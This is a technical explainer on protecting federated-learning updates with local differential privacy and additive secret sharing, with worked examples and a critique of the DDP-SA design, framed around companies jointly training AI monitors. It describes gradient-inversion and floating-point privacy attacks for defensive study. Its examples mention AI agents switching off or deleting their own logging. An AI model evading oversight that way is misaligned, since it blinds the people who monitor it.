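# Hiding client gradients with local differential privacy and additive secret sharing, and what this protects in AI oversight data

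## What the aggregator sees, and the two tools that limit it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties, called clients, that would rather not hand their data over. In each round of training, a central server, the aggregator, sends every client the current model. Each client works out how the model's parameters should change to do better on its own data and sends back that change, called its update. The aggregator averages the updates, uses the result to adjust the model and starts the next round. The raw data stay with the clients. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, distinguish federations of phones and similar devices, which can have enormous numbers of clients, from federations of companies or other organisations, which have far fewer.

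Companies that build or deploy AI systems could form a federation and train models partly on oversight data, meaning the records people use to train, check or supervise AI systems. Preference labels are an example. A reviewer reads two chatbot answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the company trains the chatbot on thousands of such marks. Each record contains a customer's request, both answers, and some evidence of what the company counts as good behaviour. Monitor verdicts are more sensitive. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads the log of what an AI agent did and marks it acceptable or suspicious, perhaps because the agent tried to switch off its own logging. One company may see only a handful of such incidents, which is a good reason to train a monitor jointly, but few companies will want competitors to read their list of incidents.

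Federated learning does not fully protect private data, because each client computes its update from that data and whoever holds the update can often work back to it. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) proposes combining two tools to prevent this. Each client adds random noise to its update, then splits the noisy result into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server. The aggregator ends up with a noisy sum over all the clients and never holds any one client's contribution. Noise and splitting protect the data in different ways, which are easy to confuse.

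### How an update gives its data away

The usual update is a gradient: a list with one number per parameter, each number being the rate at which the model's error grows as that parameter grows. Take the smallest model there is, a single linear neuron. It multiplies each entry of its input x by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias), and outputs z = w·x + b. Suppose this neuron is a toy monitor, and x = (3, 0, 5) counts what an agent did in one session: three failed logins, no deleted files, five calls to an outside server. A human reviewer flagged the session, so the right output is y = 1. With w = (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and b = 0, the neuron outputs 0.8. If the error is L = ½(z − y)², the chain rule gives

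∂L/∂w = (z − y) · x = −0.2 × (3, 0, 5) = (−0.6, 0, −1)

∂L/∂b = z − y = −0.2

The client sends these four numbers. The weight part is the private input times a constant, and the bias part is that constant, so the aggregator divides the first by the second and recovers the whole session, (3, 0, 5). Because it sent out w and b, it can also compute z = 0.8 and conclude that the reviewer's verdict, y, was 1. Recovering both exactly takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

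Clients normally compute a gradient over several records at once, which mixes the records together. If the batch also includes a second session, (1, 4, 0), which the reviewer did not flag, the same division yields roughly (0.4, 5.1, −1.4). That matches neither session, and the last entry is a count of calls to a server, which cannot be negative. As Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARES*, the division recovers a record exactly only where that record alone activates the neuron.

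Batches protect less than this suggests, though. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, had already warned that gradients can leak local data to a server just by its inspecting what it receives. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, then proved that an observer can exactly recover a single input to a network of fully connected layers, given a bias term and a mild condition that rules out zero gradients. For other networks, they started from a guessed image, computed its gradient, and adjusted the image until that gradient pointed the same way as the client's. This produced recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network and recovered several images from a batch of 100.

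Oversight data is mostly text, where the attacks work differently. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector, and the gradient of its attention weights consists of combinations of those vectors. The gradient from a short text therefore spans only a small subspace of the possible vectors, and an attacker can search for tokens whose vectors lie in it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) turned this search into a smooth optimisation to make it robust to small disturbances. On a decoder model, its reconstructions still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap when the gradients carried noise of standard deviation up to 0.001.

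Recent evidence suggests that attackers can reconstruct text from gradients, so a company with agent transcripts to protect should plan on these attacks working. The danger may be smaller for images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image classifiers and object detectors and concluded that reconstruction looks improbable in performance-optimised set-ups, even when the client trains on one image at a time. They leave open whether this result carries over to other kinds of data. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but the experiments are careful. Valadi and colleagues also point out that excessive fear can do harm. Two Swedish healthcare providers had used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure, and the project was not extended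 after the national privacy authority found that model weights might expose patient information.

### Noise, and a scale for what it buys

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed protecting survey respondents by adding noise to their answers to sensitive questions. Each respondent uses a spinner that the interviewer cannot see, which leads them to give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. An interviewer who thought there was a 10% chance that a respondent's true answer was yes can raise that to 25% on hearing a "yes". The survey can still estimate the share of the whole group whose true answer is yes. If 40% of a large sample say yes, the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%.

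Differential privacy generalises that factor of three. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring inputs differ in one protected unit, which might be a single record or everything one client contributes. Switching between them can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, δ. Warner's spinner has e^ε = 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero. In general, δ has to be very small. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that a procedure that picked one of n records at random and published it whole would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

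Whom the clients must trust depends on who adds the noise. In the central version, the aggregator receives the raw updates and adds noise to their sum, so the clients must trust it. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, and the inequality must hold for any two values the client's data could take. Warner's respondents had this kind of protection whether or not the interviewer was trustworthy. According to *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021), the local guarantee holds even if the server and every other client act maliciously, but it requires so much noise that deep networks trained this way have not been useful.

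In a compromise that *DisAgg* (2026) calls distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a share of the noise. A secure aggregation protocol then reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the aggregator, with all the noise included. However, one client's share of the noise is usually too small to protect that client alone, as *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) acknowledges. Wei and colleagues also use "distributed" in their title, but their clients each add enough noise to meet a local guarantee and then hide the noisy update as well.

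That ordering is safe because differential privacy is invariant under post-processing. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, anything computed from M's output without going back to the private data is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. The proof for a fixed computation is short. If some set of final results separated x from x′ better than the inequality allows, the set of M's outputs that lead to those results would separate them equally well, so M would violate the inequality. So once a client has added its noise, no splitting, summing, averaging or attack that uses only the noisy output can raise the privacy loss. Wei and colleagues build their end-to-end theorem on this. The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, but it doesn't establish how much smaller the loss is for someone who sees only the sum.

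The pair (ε, δ) is awkward for Gaussian noise because a single mechanism satisfies a whole curve of such pairs. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaced the pair with one number, μ. An observer has the output and two candidate inputs, and must decide which input produced it. A mechanism has privacy loss μ if that decision is at least as hard as deciding whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. If the protected quantity can differ by at most Δ between the two inputs (its sensitivity) and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then μ = Δ/σ.

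At μ = 1, an observer choosing between two equally likely inputs is right about 69% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. The figure follows from the formula for the observer's best advantage in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), which is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, with Φ the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. An observer who will tolerate false alarms 5% of the time catches the true case 26% of the time. To get back to ε there is an exact conversion, which *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) writes as

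δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the solution is ε ≈ 4.4, a factor of about 80. This is consistent with the 69% success rate because the factor of 80 concerns rare outputs. The evidence for the true input exceeds it in about one in 20,000 draws, and the median draw multiplies the odds by only 1.65. Warner's spinner has an ε a quarter as large, but it lets the same observer guess right 75% of the time and corresponds to μ ≈ 1.35. Comparing mechanisms by ε alone can therefore be badly misleading. The conversion from (ε, δ) to μ can also fail, because some guarantees correspond to no finite μ. For example, no finite μ describes a procedure that publishes the raw data with a small probability.

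### Splitting a number so that nobody holds it

Secret sharing involves no such trade. Additive secret sharing splits a number into m random pieces that sum to it modulo p, where p is a large prime and "modulo" means that counting starts again from zero on reaching p. With p = 101 and three servers, a client could share the number 42 like this:

Shares: 17, 88 and 38.

Recovery: 17 + 88 + 38 = 143, and 143 − 101 = 42.

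The client draws 17 and 88 at random and picks 38 so that the three shares add up to the secret modulo 101. Someone who holds only 17 and 88 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have, because every value from 0 to 100 remains possible and each goes with exactly one third share. If every client sends one share to each server and each server adds up the shares it receives, the servers' totals are themselves shares of the sum of all the clients' numbers. *PRECAD* (2021) states that an attacker with all but one of a client's shares learns nothing beyond what the sum itself reveals. That exception matters because the sum can still reveal information about individual clients.

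The drawback is fragility. If one server goes offline, the other pieces are useless and the round fails. Threshold secret sharing lets any t of the m pieces recover the number while any t − 1 reveal nothing. The standard construction, Adi Shamir's from 1979, hides the secret as the point where a random curve crosses the vertical axis. With t = 2 and m = 3 the curve is a straight line, say 42 + 7x modulo 101:

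Shares: 49, 56 and 63, the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3.

Recovery from the first two: 2 × 49 − 56 = 42.

The secret can now be recovered even if one server drops out, but two servers can collude to read it. The additive scheme would have required all three to collude.

Wei and colleagues chose additive sharing and prove it secure against semi-honest parties. A semi-honest party, also called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol exactly but stores everything it sees and tries to learn from it, with no time limit. Such a party could carry out the gradient attacks of Geiping and colleagues and of Kalikman and colleagues. The assumption excludes a server that drops or forges messages and an aggregator that sends out a doctored model. It therefore excludes the attack by Gong and colleagues, in which the server sets the weights so that different records activate different neurons, which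 restores the clean division even for large batches. Wei and colleagues do allow for collusion. Their adversary may control all but one of the share servers and collude with a limited number of clients.

### What "hiding the gradient" can mean

People use "hiding client gradients" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is that the aggregator never receives the client's gradient. Additive secret sharing achieves this, and NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "input privacy".

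A more demanding meaning is that the aggregator cannot estimate the gradient, or the data behind it, from what it receives. Secret sharing does not ensure this, because the aggregator still gets the exact sum. If it knows the other clients' updates, it can subtract them to recover the remaining one. Even without those updates, a sum can reveal training data. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary client, who sees only successive versions of the shared model, can work out the average gradient from the difference between them and remove its own part. It then guesses sentences, checks each against the average, subtracts the contribution of every confirmed sentence and repeats the search on the remainder. In their tests, which used averages without noise, this recovered up to 80.2% of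 the other clients' sentences word for word, with no false positives. Adding noise limits what the aggregator can estimate, and μ measures how well it does so.

Neither tool guarantees the strongest form of privacy, in which nobody can infer facts about the client by any route. Suppose every company in a federation builds its agents on the same underlying model, and the jointly trained monitor responds strongly to agents that delete their logs. Anyone who knows that a particular company uses that model can make a good guess about its agents. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the difference that one client's own contribution makes, and the guess would have been nearly as good had that company sent in random numbers. Inferential privacy bounds everything an observer could infer, but it requires assumptions about how the clients' data resemble one another. For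 companies that buy from the same few model developers, the resemblance may be strong.

### A worked example with 100 clients

Suppose 100 companies train a shared monitor, each on its own verdicts, and all of them take part in each of 100 rounds. Before sending an update, a company scales it down to length 1 if it is longer, so the clipping bound is C = 1. The company then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 to every coordinate and splits the result into additive shares. The noise is meant to hide the change if one company's whole update were replaced by any other update it could have sent.

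Two updates of length at most 1 can differ by at most 2, when they point in opposite directions. For an observer who obtains one company's noisy update from one round, μ = 2/2 = 1. The figures above therefore apply, with a 69% success rate at guessing between two equally likely options and an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001.

Even so, in a model with a million parameters the noise vector has a length of about 2,000, while the update has a length of at most 1. But an observer comparing two specific candidate updates can ignore every direction except the line between them, and along that line the noise has a standard deviation of only 2. This is why μ does not fall as the model grows, even though reconstructing an update from scratch gets much harder. If the share servers do their job, the aggregator sees only the sum of 100 such updates, with noise of standard deviation 20 in each coordinate.

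## Choosing the privacy unit, the clipping bound and the noise

The privacy loss in the worked example, μ = 1, depends on how far apart two possible updates from one company can be and how much noise the company adds. The companies choose both, but they first need to agree on what they want to hide.

### One record, one company or a group

Suppose one of the 100 companies holds 3,000 monitor verdicts, and 40 of them concern an agent that tried to switch off its own logging. The privacy unit is one record if the company wants to hide each verdict, so that nobody can tell whether a particular incident is in its data. The unit is one client if the company wants to hide its whole update, so that nobody can tell whether its agents tamper with logs at all.

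A record-level guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. If δ is zero and adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, then adding or removing k records changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1 per record, the 40 incidents together have ε = 4, a factor of about 55. All 3,000 verdicts together have ε = 300, which gives no meaningful protection. So the company could hide each individual incident and still reveal that its agents keep deleting logs, which may well be the fact it most wants to keep from competitors.

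A client-level guarantee limits the whole update, however many records went into it, so a company with more data needs no more noise. Its extra data should make the update more accurate. In experiments on two standard sets of small images, *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that client-level noise did less damage when each client held more examples.

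Sometimes even one client is too small a unit. If ten of the companies are subsidiaries of one AI developer, that developer may want to hide what all ten have in common. Replacing one update moves the sum by at most 2, but replacing all ten can move it by up to 20, so hiding the group in the sum at the same μ takes ten times the noise.

### Clipping, and why the bound counts twice

Noise can only hide a difference of limited size, and a raw gradient can be any size, so the client clips the gradient first. It computes the gradient's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if that exceeds the clipping bound C, multiplies every entry by C and divides by the length. The toy monitor's gradient from the previous section, (−0.6, 0, −1, −0.2), has length 1.18, and clipping it to C = 1 gives about (−0.51, 0, −0.85, −0.17). Clipping alone does not hide the private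 session, because it shrinks every entry by the same factor. Dividing the first three entries by the fourth still gives the session, (3, 0, 5).

Clipped updates can still point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2C if the aim is to hide which update a company sent.

Many papers use a more lenient convention, in which one of the two datasets lacks the client. A missing client counts as a vector of zeros, so the difference is at most C. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* uses this convention and notes that replacement would double ε. Koskela, Kulkarni and Raninen (2026), in *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning*, give the same factor of 2 for sums of clipped gradients. The factor is only √2 for the covariance matrices they also release, because these contain products of a record with itself,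 and two such products cannot point in opposite directions.

With C = 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, the lenient convention gives μ = 0.5, or ε of about 2 at δ = 0.00001. Replacement gives μ = 1, or ε of about 4.4, for the same noise and δ. The privacy parameters of two designs are therefore comparable only under the same convention. Local differential privacy covers replacement by definition, so its noise must be calibrated to a sensitivity of 2C.

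A smaller clipping bound C reduces the noise, which scales with C, but it adds bias. Suppose a model has one parameter and three companies send updates of 4, −1 and −1. The sum is 2, so the parameter should go up. With C = 1, the clipped updates are 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, so the parameter goes down. In a federation that trains a monitor, the company with the large update may have seen a kind of incident that the shared model doesn't yet recognise, and clipping shrinks that company's update the most.

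### Laplace noise or Gaussian noise

Laplace and Gaussian noise, the two usual choices, require different measures of an update's size. Laplace noise with scale b has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so changing one entry of the update by t changes the density of the output by a factor of at most e^(|t|/b). These factors multiply across entries, so the privacy loss depends on the sum of the absolute differences. If that sum is at most Δ₁, a scale of b = Δ₁/ε gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. With Gaussian noise, the loss depends on the Euclidean length of the difference, and δ cannot be zero.

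For the four-entry toy gradient it hardly matters, since the absolute values sum to 1.8 and the Euclidean length is 1.18. But for d entries of equal size the sum of absolute values is √d times the length, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. Suppose such an update has a million equal entries:

- Gaussian noise: clipping to length 1 leaves 0.001 in each entry, and the noise has standard deviation 2, which is 2,000 times as large.
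- Laplace noise at ε = 4.4: clipping the sum of absolute values to 1 leaves 0.000001 in each entry, and the noise has standard deviation 0.64, which is about 640,000 times as large.

The gap between a gradient's L1 and L2 norms narrows when a few entries make up most of the gradient, and it disappears when only one entry is nonzero. *Differentially Private Multivariate Statistics with an Application to Contingency Table Analysis* (2022) shows that the number of dimensions affects the comparison between Laplace and Gaussian noise only through the ratio of the two sensitivities, and that Gaussian noise does better whenever μ is below about 3.9. Noise distributions between the two don't seem to help either. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025), Rinberg trained models privately with a family of distributions ranging from Laplace to Gaussian, and Gaussian noise did at least as well as any other.

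Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) proved in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* that, as the number of dimensions grows, no other noise a client could add gives a better trade-off between privacy and squared error than Gaussian noise, at least for the small values of δ that people use. The theorem doesn't specify how many dimensions are enough, and in low dimensions they found distributions with up to 15% less error. They also found a mistake in the proof for a rival mechanism that was claimed to have a tenth of the error of Gaussian noise. A designer with a large model can treat the choice of Gaussian noise as settled and look for improvements elsewhere.

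### What it costs to hide each company separately

The variances of independent noise add, so if each of the 100 companies adds noise with standard deviation 2, the noise has standard deviation 20 on the sum and 0.2 on the average. Over d coordinates, noise of 0.2 in each has a length of about 0.2√d. The averaged update has a length of at most 1, and less if the companies' updates partly disagree. The noise is therefore about as long as the longest possible averaged update at d = 25, and about 200 times as long at a million parameters.

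That need not stop training, because the noise is fresh in each round while the useful direction persists. But averaging over 100 rounds cuts the noise only by a factor of 10, leaving it 20 times longer than the signal, and each round adds to the privacy loss. Adding companies also reduces the noise only with the square root of their number. For the noise to be as short as the signal in a single round, a million-parameter model needs four million clients. There are far fewer AI companies than that, though a federation of phones might have enough clients.

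A smaller model is the more practical remedy. Koskela and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer on its features; one of their networks produced 768 features. A monitor built this way to output a single suspicion score would have 769 parameters, including the bias, and the noise on its average would be about 5.5 times as long as the signal.

### Noise sized for the sum

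The companies can get much better accuracy if they add only enough noise to protect the sum. For the sum to have μ = 1, the total noise needs a standard deviation of 2. Each of the 100 companies can then add noise with a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 in each coordinate of the average. The table shows the length of the noise on the averaged update, which has length at most 1 before noise is added.

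| Noise each company adds | μ for one company's noisy update | Noise length, 25 parameters | Noise length, 769 parameters | Noise length, 1,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 20 |

The small monitor becomes trainable, with noise about half as long as the signal. For the large monitor, the noise still exceeds the signal with 100 companies, but the two would match with 2,000 companies, compared with four million under local noise. With n clients, the noise is smaller than under local noise by a factor of √n. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism* shows that, up to constants, the error matches what a trusted aggregator would get by adding the noise itself.

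The second column shows the protection for a single company's update. At μ = 10, an observer who obtains one company's noisy update and must choose between two candidates for it picks the wrong one about once in 3.5 million tries. The matching ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 92. The noise therefore gives that company practically no protection on its own, and its privacy depends on the share servers keeping their shares separate and on the other 99 companies actually adding their noise.

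Koskela and colleagues make the opposite complaint about local noise in designs that protect records. If a fixed number of records is split among more clients, and each client adds enough noise to protect its records on its own, the total noise rises with the number of clients.

Google has moved its keyboard training off this scale. Its earlier system combined secure aggregation with noise that the phones added in shares. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data that only approved programs can decrypt. Those programs run inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the operator cannot look into and that can prove to outsiders what code they run. The programs add the noise once, as a trusted aggregator would. The new models are more accurate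 at smaller privacy budgets, but their users have to trust the chip makers, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. Competing laboratories might accept that, but they would also have to accept sending their raw data off site, if only in encrypted form.

### Which unit does DDP-SA protect?

DDP-SA, which combines local noise with additive secret sharing, protects individual records, although Wei and colleagues describe its privacy guarantee as holding "at the client level". Each client computes a separate gradient for every record and, if needed, scales it down so that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most a threshold, Δ. The client adds up these clipped gradients, adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to every entry of the sum, with ε = 0.1, and divides by its number of records. Adding or removing one record changes the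 sum by at most Δ, so the noise gives ε = 0.1 for one record in one round.

The same noise gives the client as a whole very little protection. In the experiments, two to six clients shared 6,000 training records evenly, so each held 1,000 to 3,000. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be as large as 1,000Δ, so two such sums can differ by 2,000Δ. Dividing this by the noise scale of 10Δ gives a privacy loss of ε = 200, or 600 for 3,000 records. An ε of 200 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e^200, a number with 87 digits before the decimal point.

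These are worst cases. Two clients with similar data would send sums that lie much closer together, and in the experiments all the clients drew their data from one distribution. But local differential privacy must hold for any two values the data could take, and companies have a reason to pool their data because their incidents differ.

Mistaking record-level privacy for client-level privacy also makes local noise seem less harmful to accuracy than it is. DDP-SA lost little accuracy because a noise scale of 10Δ is small beside a sum that can reach 3,000Δ, and because the model had only three parameters. Hiding a client's whole gradient at ε = 0.1 would take a noise scale of 20,000Δ to 60,000Δ, 2,000 to 6,000 times as large. A company that only wants to hide individual incidents can still use DDP-SA unchanged, as long as it understands that the guarantee covers individual records.

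Like Wei and colleagues, *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) adopts what it calls client-side local differential privacy but defines neighbouring datasets as differing by one sample. An older and widely known design, *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020), uses a far smaller unit, a single weight of the model. Sun and colleagues reported losing only 0.97% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 1 per weight. If an observer could link all of one client's weights, however, the privacy losses would add up, and a million weights would give a total ε of one million. To prevent this linking, clients send every weight separately, anonymously and after a random delay. A federation of 100 named companies that each send a full vector of shares lacks this protection.

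The threshold is also a problem because it comes from the private data. DDP-SA sets Δ to the median size of the unclipped gradients. A follow-up, *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026), goes further and lets each client reset the threshold in every round, for every layer of the model, to the median of its own gradient sizes. On the same small regression task, the model explained 99% of the variance in the test data at ε of about 0.1, whereas the fixed threshold had needed 0.4.

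But the privacy proof holds only "conditioned on" the threshold, so it treats a number computed from the private data as public. Suppose a client has five records with gradient sizes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 5 and 5. The threshold is their median, 0.1. If one of the small gradients is replaced with another 5, the threshold jumps to 5 and the client adds 50 times as much noise. In a model with many parameters, anyone who obtains the noisy update can estimate the noise level from the spread of its entries and tell the two datasets apart. The accuracy gain may be real, but the stated ε does not cover what the noise level reveals. The client could avoid this by taking its threshold from public data or from earlier results that already have noise added.

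### Shaping the noise

Several recent methods preserve accuracy by adding less noise in the directions that matter to the model. *GeoClip* (2025) uses noisy gradients that the training has already released to estimate the directions in which gradients tend to vary. It then clips and adds noise in a coordinate system fitted to those directions. This estimation is post-processing, so it causes no extra privacy loss, and in tests on synthetic and real data *GeoClip* converged faster than other adaptive clipping methods. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) rescales each parameter separately with a noisy estimate of its typical squared gradient. It beat the clipping methods it was compared with on image and language tasks, although it ignores correlations between parameters. Both build on the standard private training algorithm, in which one trusted party adds the noise, so their results don't show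 how much they would help a company that adds its own noise locally.

*Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers for local noise. The method uses a public model to find the input directions that change the model's output most. Each client stretches its data along those directions, clips the result, adds noise and then reverses the stretch. This leaves less noise in the directions the model is sensitive to and more in the others. The privacy guarantee is unchanged because the directions come from a public model. On a ten-class image task at ε = 7.5, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 49.8% with PrivUnit2, a mechanism designed for vectors of fixed length, and from 11.8% to 19.9% with Laplace noise. Accuracy without noise was 83.7%. At ε = 1, the improved PrivUnit2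 reached 14.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. The experiments privatised data representations with 16 to 64 entries, not gradients, so the same gain can't be assumed for a million parameters without a test.

Koskela and colleagues scale the noise to the sum. The clients first release a noisy estimate of the few directions in which their features vary most, and the aggregator uses it to rescale every later step. At a total ε of 2, counted per record, the method needed fewer rounds than ordinary noisy gradient descent and reached a higher accuracy. On a dataset with 561 features, the estimate required sending between 16,885 and 68,140 numbers, compared with 157,641 for the full covariance matrix.

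Some reductions in noise come from better proofs, without changing how the noise is added. For models whose parameters must lie on a curved surface, *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a record-level analysis that requires five to six times less noise than the closest earlier method. Even if a reduction of that size carried over to local noise that protects whole companies, the noise in the million-parameter monitor would still be more than 30 times as long as the averaged update.

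## Running one round: encoding, sharing, adding and decoding

A company's noisy update is a list of fractions, but secret sharing works on whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Each company therefore converts its fractions to whole numbers before splitting them into shares, and the aggregator converts the sum back to a fraction. An example with three companies, three share servers, p = 101 and one coordinate of the update shows the whole procedure.

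1. Each company clips its update to length 1. Suppose this leaves 0.31, 0.62 and 0.38 in the coordinate.
2. Each company adds its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. The draws are 1.43, 3.35 and −1.46, so the noisy values are 1.74, 3.97 and −1.08.
3. Each company multiplies its value by 10 and rounds, which gives 17, 40 and −11. Modulo 101, −11 is 90.
4. Each company splits its number into three random shares that add up to it modulo 101 and sends one share to each server.
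5. Each server adds up the shares it receives, modulo 101, and sends its total to the aggregator.
6. The aggregator adds the three totals, modulo 101.
7. The aggregator decodes the result. A number from 0 to 50 stands for itself, and a number from 51 to 100 stands for that number minus 101. Dividing by 10 undoes the scaling.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
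| Company A | 62 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
| Company B | 5 | 88 | 48 | 40 |
| Company C | 71 | 14 | 5 | −11 |
| Total modulo 101 | 37 | 31 | 79 | 46 |

The servers' totals add up to 147, which is 46 modulo 101. This matches 17 + 40 − 11 because adding down the columns first gives the same answer as adding along the rows. The aggregator decodes 46 to 4.6. Exact arithmetic would have given 4.63, and the sum without noise would have been 1.31.

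DDP-SA follows the same steps with Laplace noise and ten decimal places instead of one. Wei and colleagues then have the aggregator multiply the sum by one client's share of the total data. This gives the right average only if all clients hold the same number of records, as they did in the tests. If the companies' datasets differ in size and the federation wants to weight them by size, each company has to apply its own weight before it adds noise, because nobody can access its update afterwards.

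### How large p has to be

If Company C's value had been 11 instead of −11, the sum would have been 68, and the aggregator would have decoded it as −33. It could not have detected the error and would have pushed the parameter in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues ask that p exceed the largest possible total. But half of the range represents negative numbers, so p needs to be more than twice that total.

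For the federation of 100 companies, each coordinate of the summed updates lies between −100 and 100, and it reaches either limit only if every company puts its whole update into that coordinate. The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 20 and no upper limit, but it practically never exceeds ten standard deviations, or 200. So p has to cover the range from −300 to 300. That takes 600,000 values, or 20 bits per number, with three decimal places, and 43 bits with ten.

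This makes the communication totals that Wei and colleagues give look too low. They count four bytes, or 32 bits, for every share. With ten decimal places, 32 bits cover only sums between about −0.21 and 0.21. Using fewer decimal places would solve the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. *DisAgg* calls a p of at least 2³² the standard choice and reports that rounding at that size has a negligible effect on accuracy. In the 100-company federation, a p of that size would leave room for six decimal places.

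### What goes wrong without a modulus

Hiding the secret also depends on the modulus. Suppose a company shares the number 17 between two parties by drawing a random r between −10 and 10, giving r to one party and 17 − r to the other. The second party receives something between 7 and 27. If it receives 25, it knows that the secret is at least 15. If the company instead draws r from 0 to 100 and works modulo 101, a second party that receives 25 can't rule out any value of the secret.

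FeatureCloud, a platform for federated analysis of biomedical data, uses this kind of additive sharing with a much larger range. Burankova, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Batch effects can impair federated learning in multi-center omics studies*, used it to remove laboratory-specific distortions from molecular data held at several centres. Each client draws all but one of its pieces as random integers between −2⁴³ and 2⁴³, and makes the last by subtracting their sum from the data. The other clients act as the share servers.

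An observer who holds all the pieces except one random one can add them up to get the secret minus a random number in that range. If the observer is choosing between two candidate secrets that differ by D, it can rule out the wrong one with probability of about D/2⁴⁴. For D = 1,000 that is one chance in 18 billion, which is negligible. But the probability grows with the size of the encoded numbers. With ten decimal places, −1 and 1 are 20 billion steps apart, and the observer can rule out the wrong one about 0.11% of the time. If two candidate updates differed by that much in each of 1,000 coordinates, this would rise to about 68%.

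The pieces therefore hide the data only approximately, and how well depends on the encoding. The client must also round its data to integers before subtracting, because 17.25 minus any integer still ends in .25 or .75, which reveals the fraction. Drawing shares from the full range of 64-bit integers and letting the sums wrap around modulo 2⁶⁴, as most processors do by default, removes the leak caused by a limited range. Additive sharing works with any modulus, but the standard form of threshold sharing needs a prime modulus because recovering the secret involves division.

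### Drawing the noise as whole numbers

In DDP-SA, each client adds its noise in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then rounds. The rounding is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken privacy, but the noise can leak information because a computer can't draw from a true Laplace or Gaussian distribution. Floating-point numbers have gaps between them, and the usual sampling formulas never produce some of these numbers. Ilya Mironov first exposed this in 2012, as *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recounts. The unreachable numbers, which *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) calls "holes", fall in different places for different inputs. If there are two candidate inputs, an output that falls in a hole for one proves that the other is the true one.

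*Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended Mironov's attack from Laplace to Gaussian noise and showed that it works against the samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and Go, including those used by open-source privacy libraries. DDP-SA runs on PyTorch, whose default numbers have 32 bits. Near 1, these numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, which is 1,000 times the step of a ten-decimal encoding, so rounding to ten decimals leaves these gaps in place.

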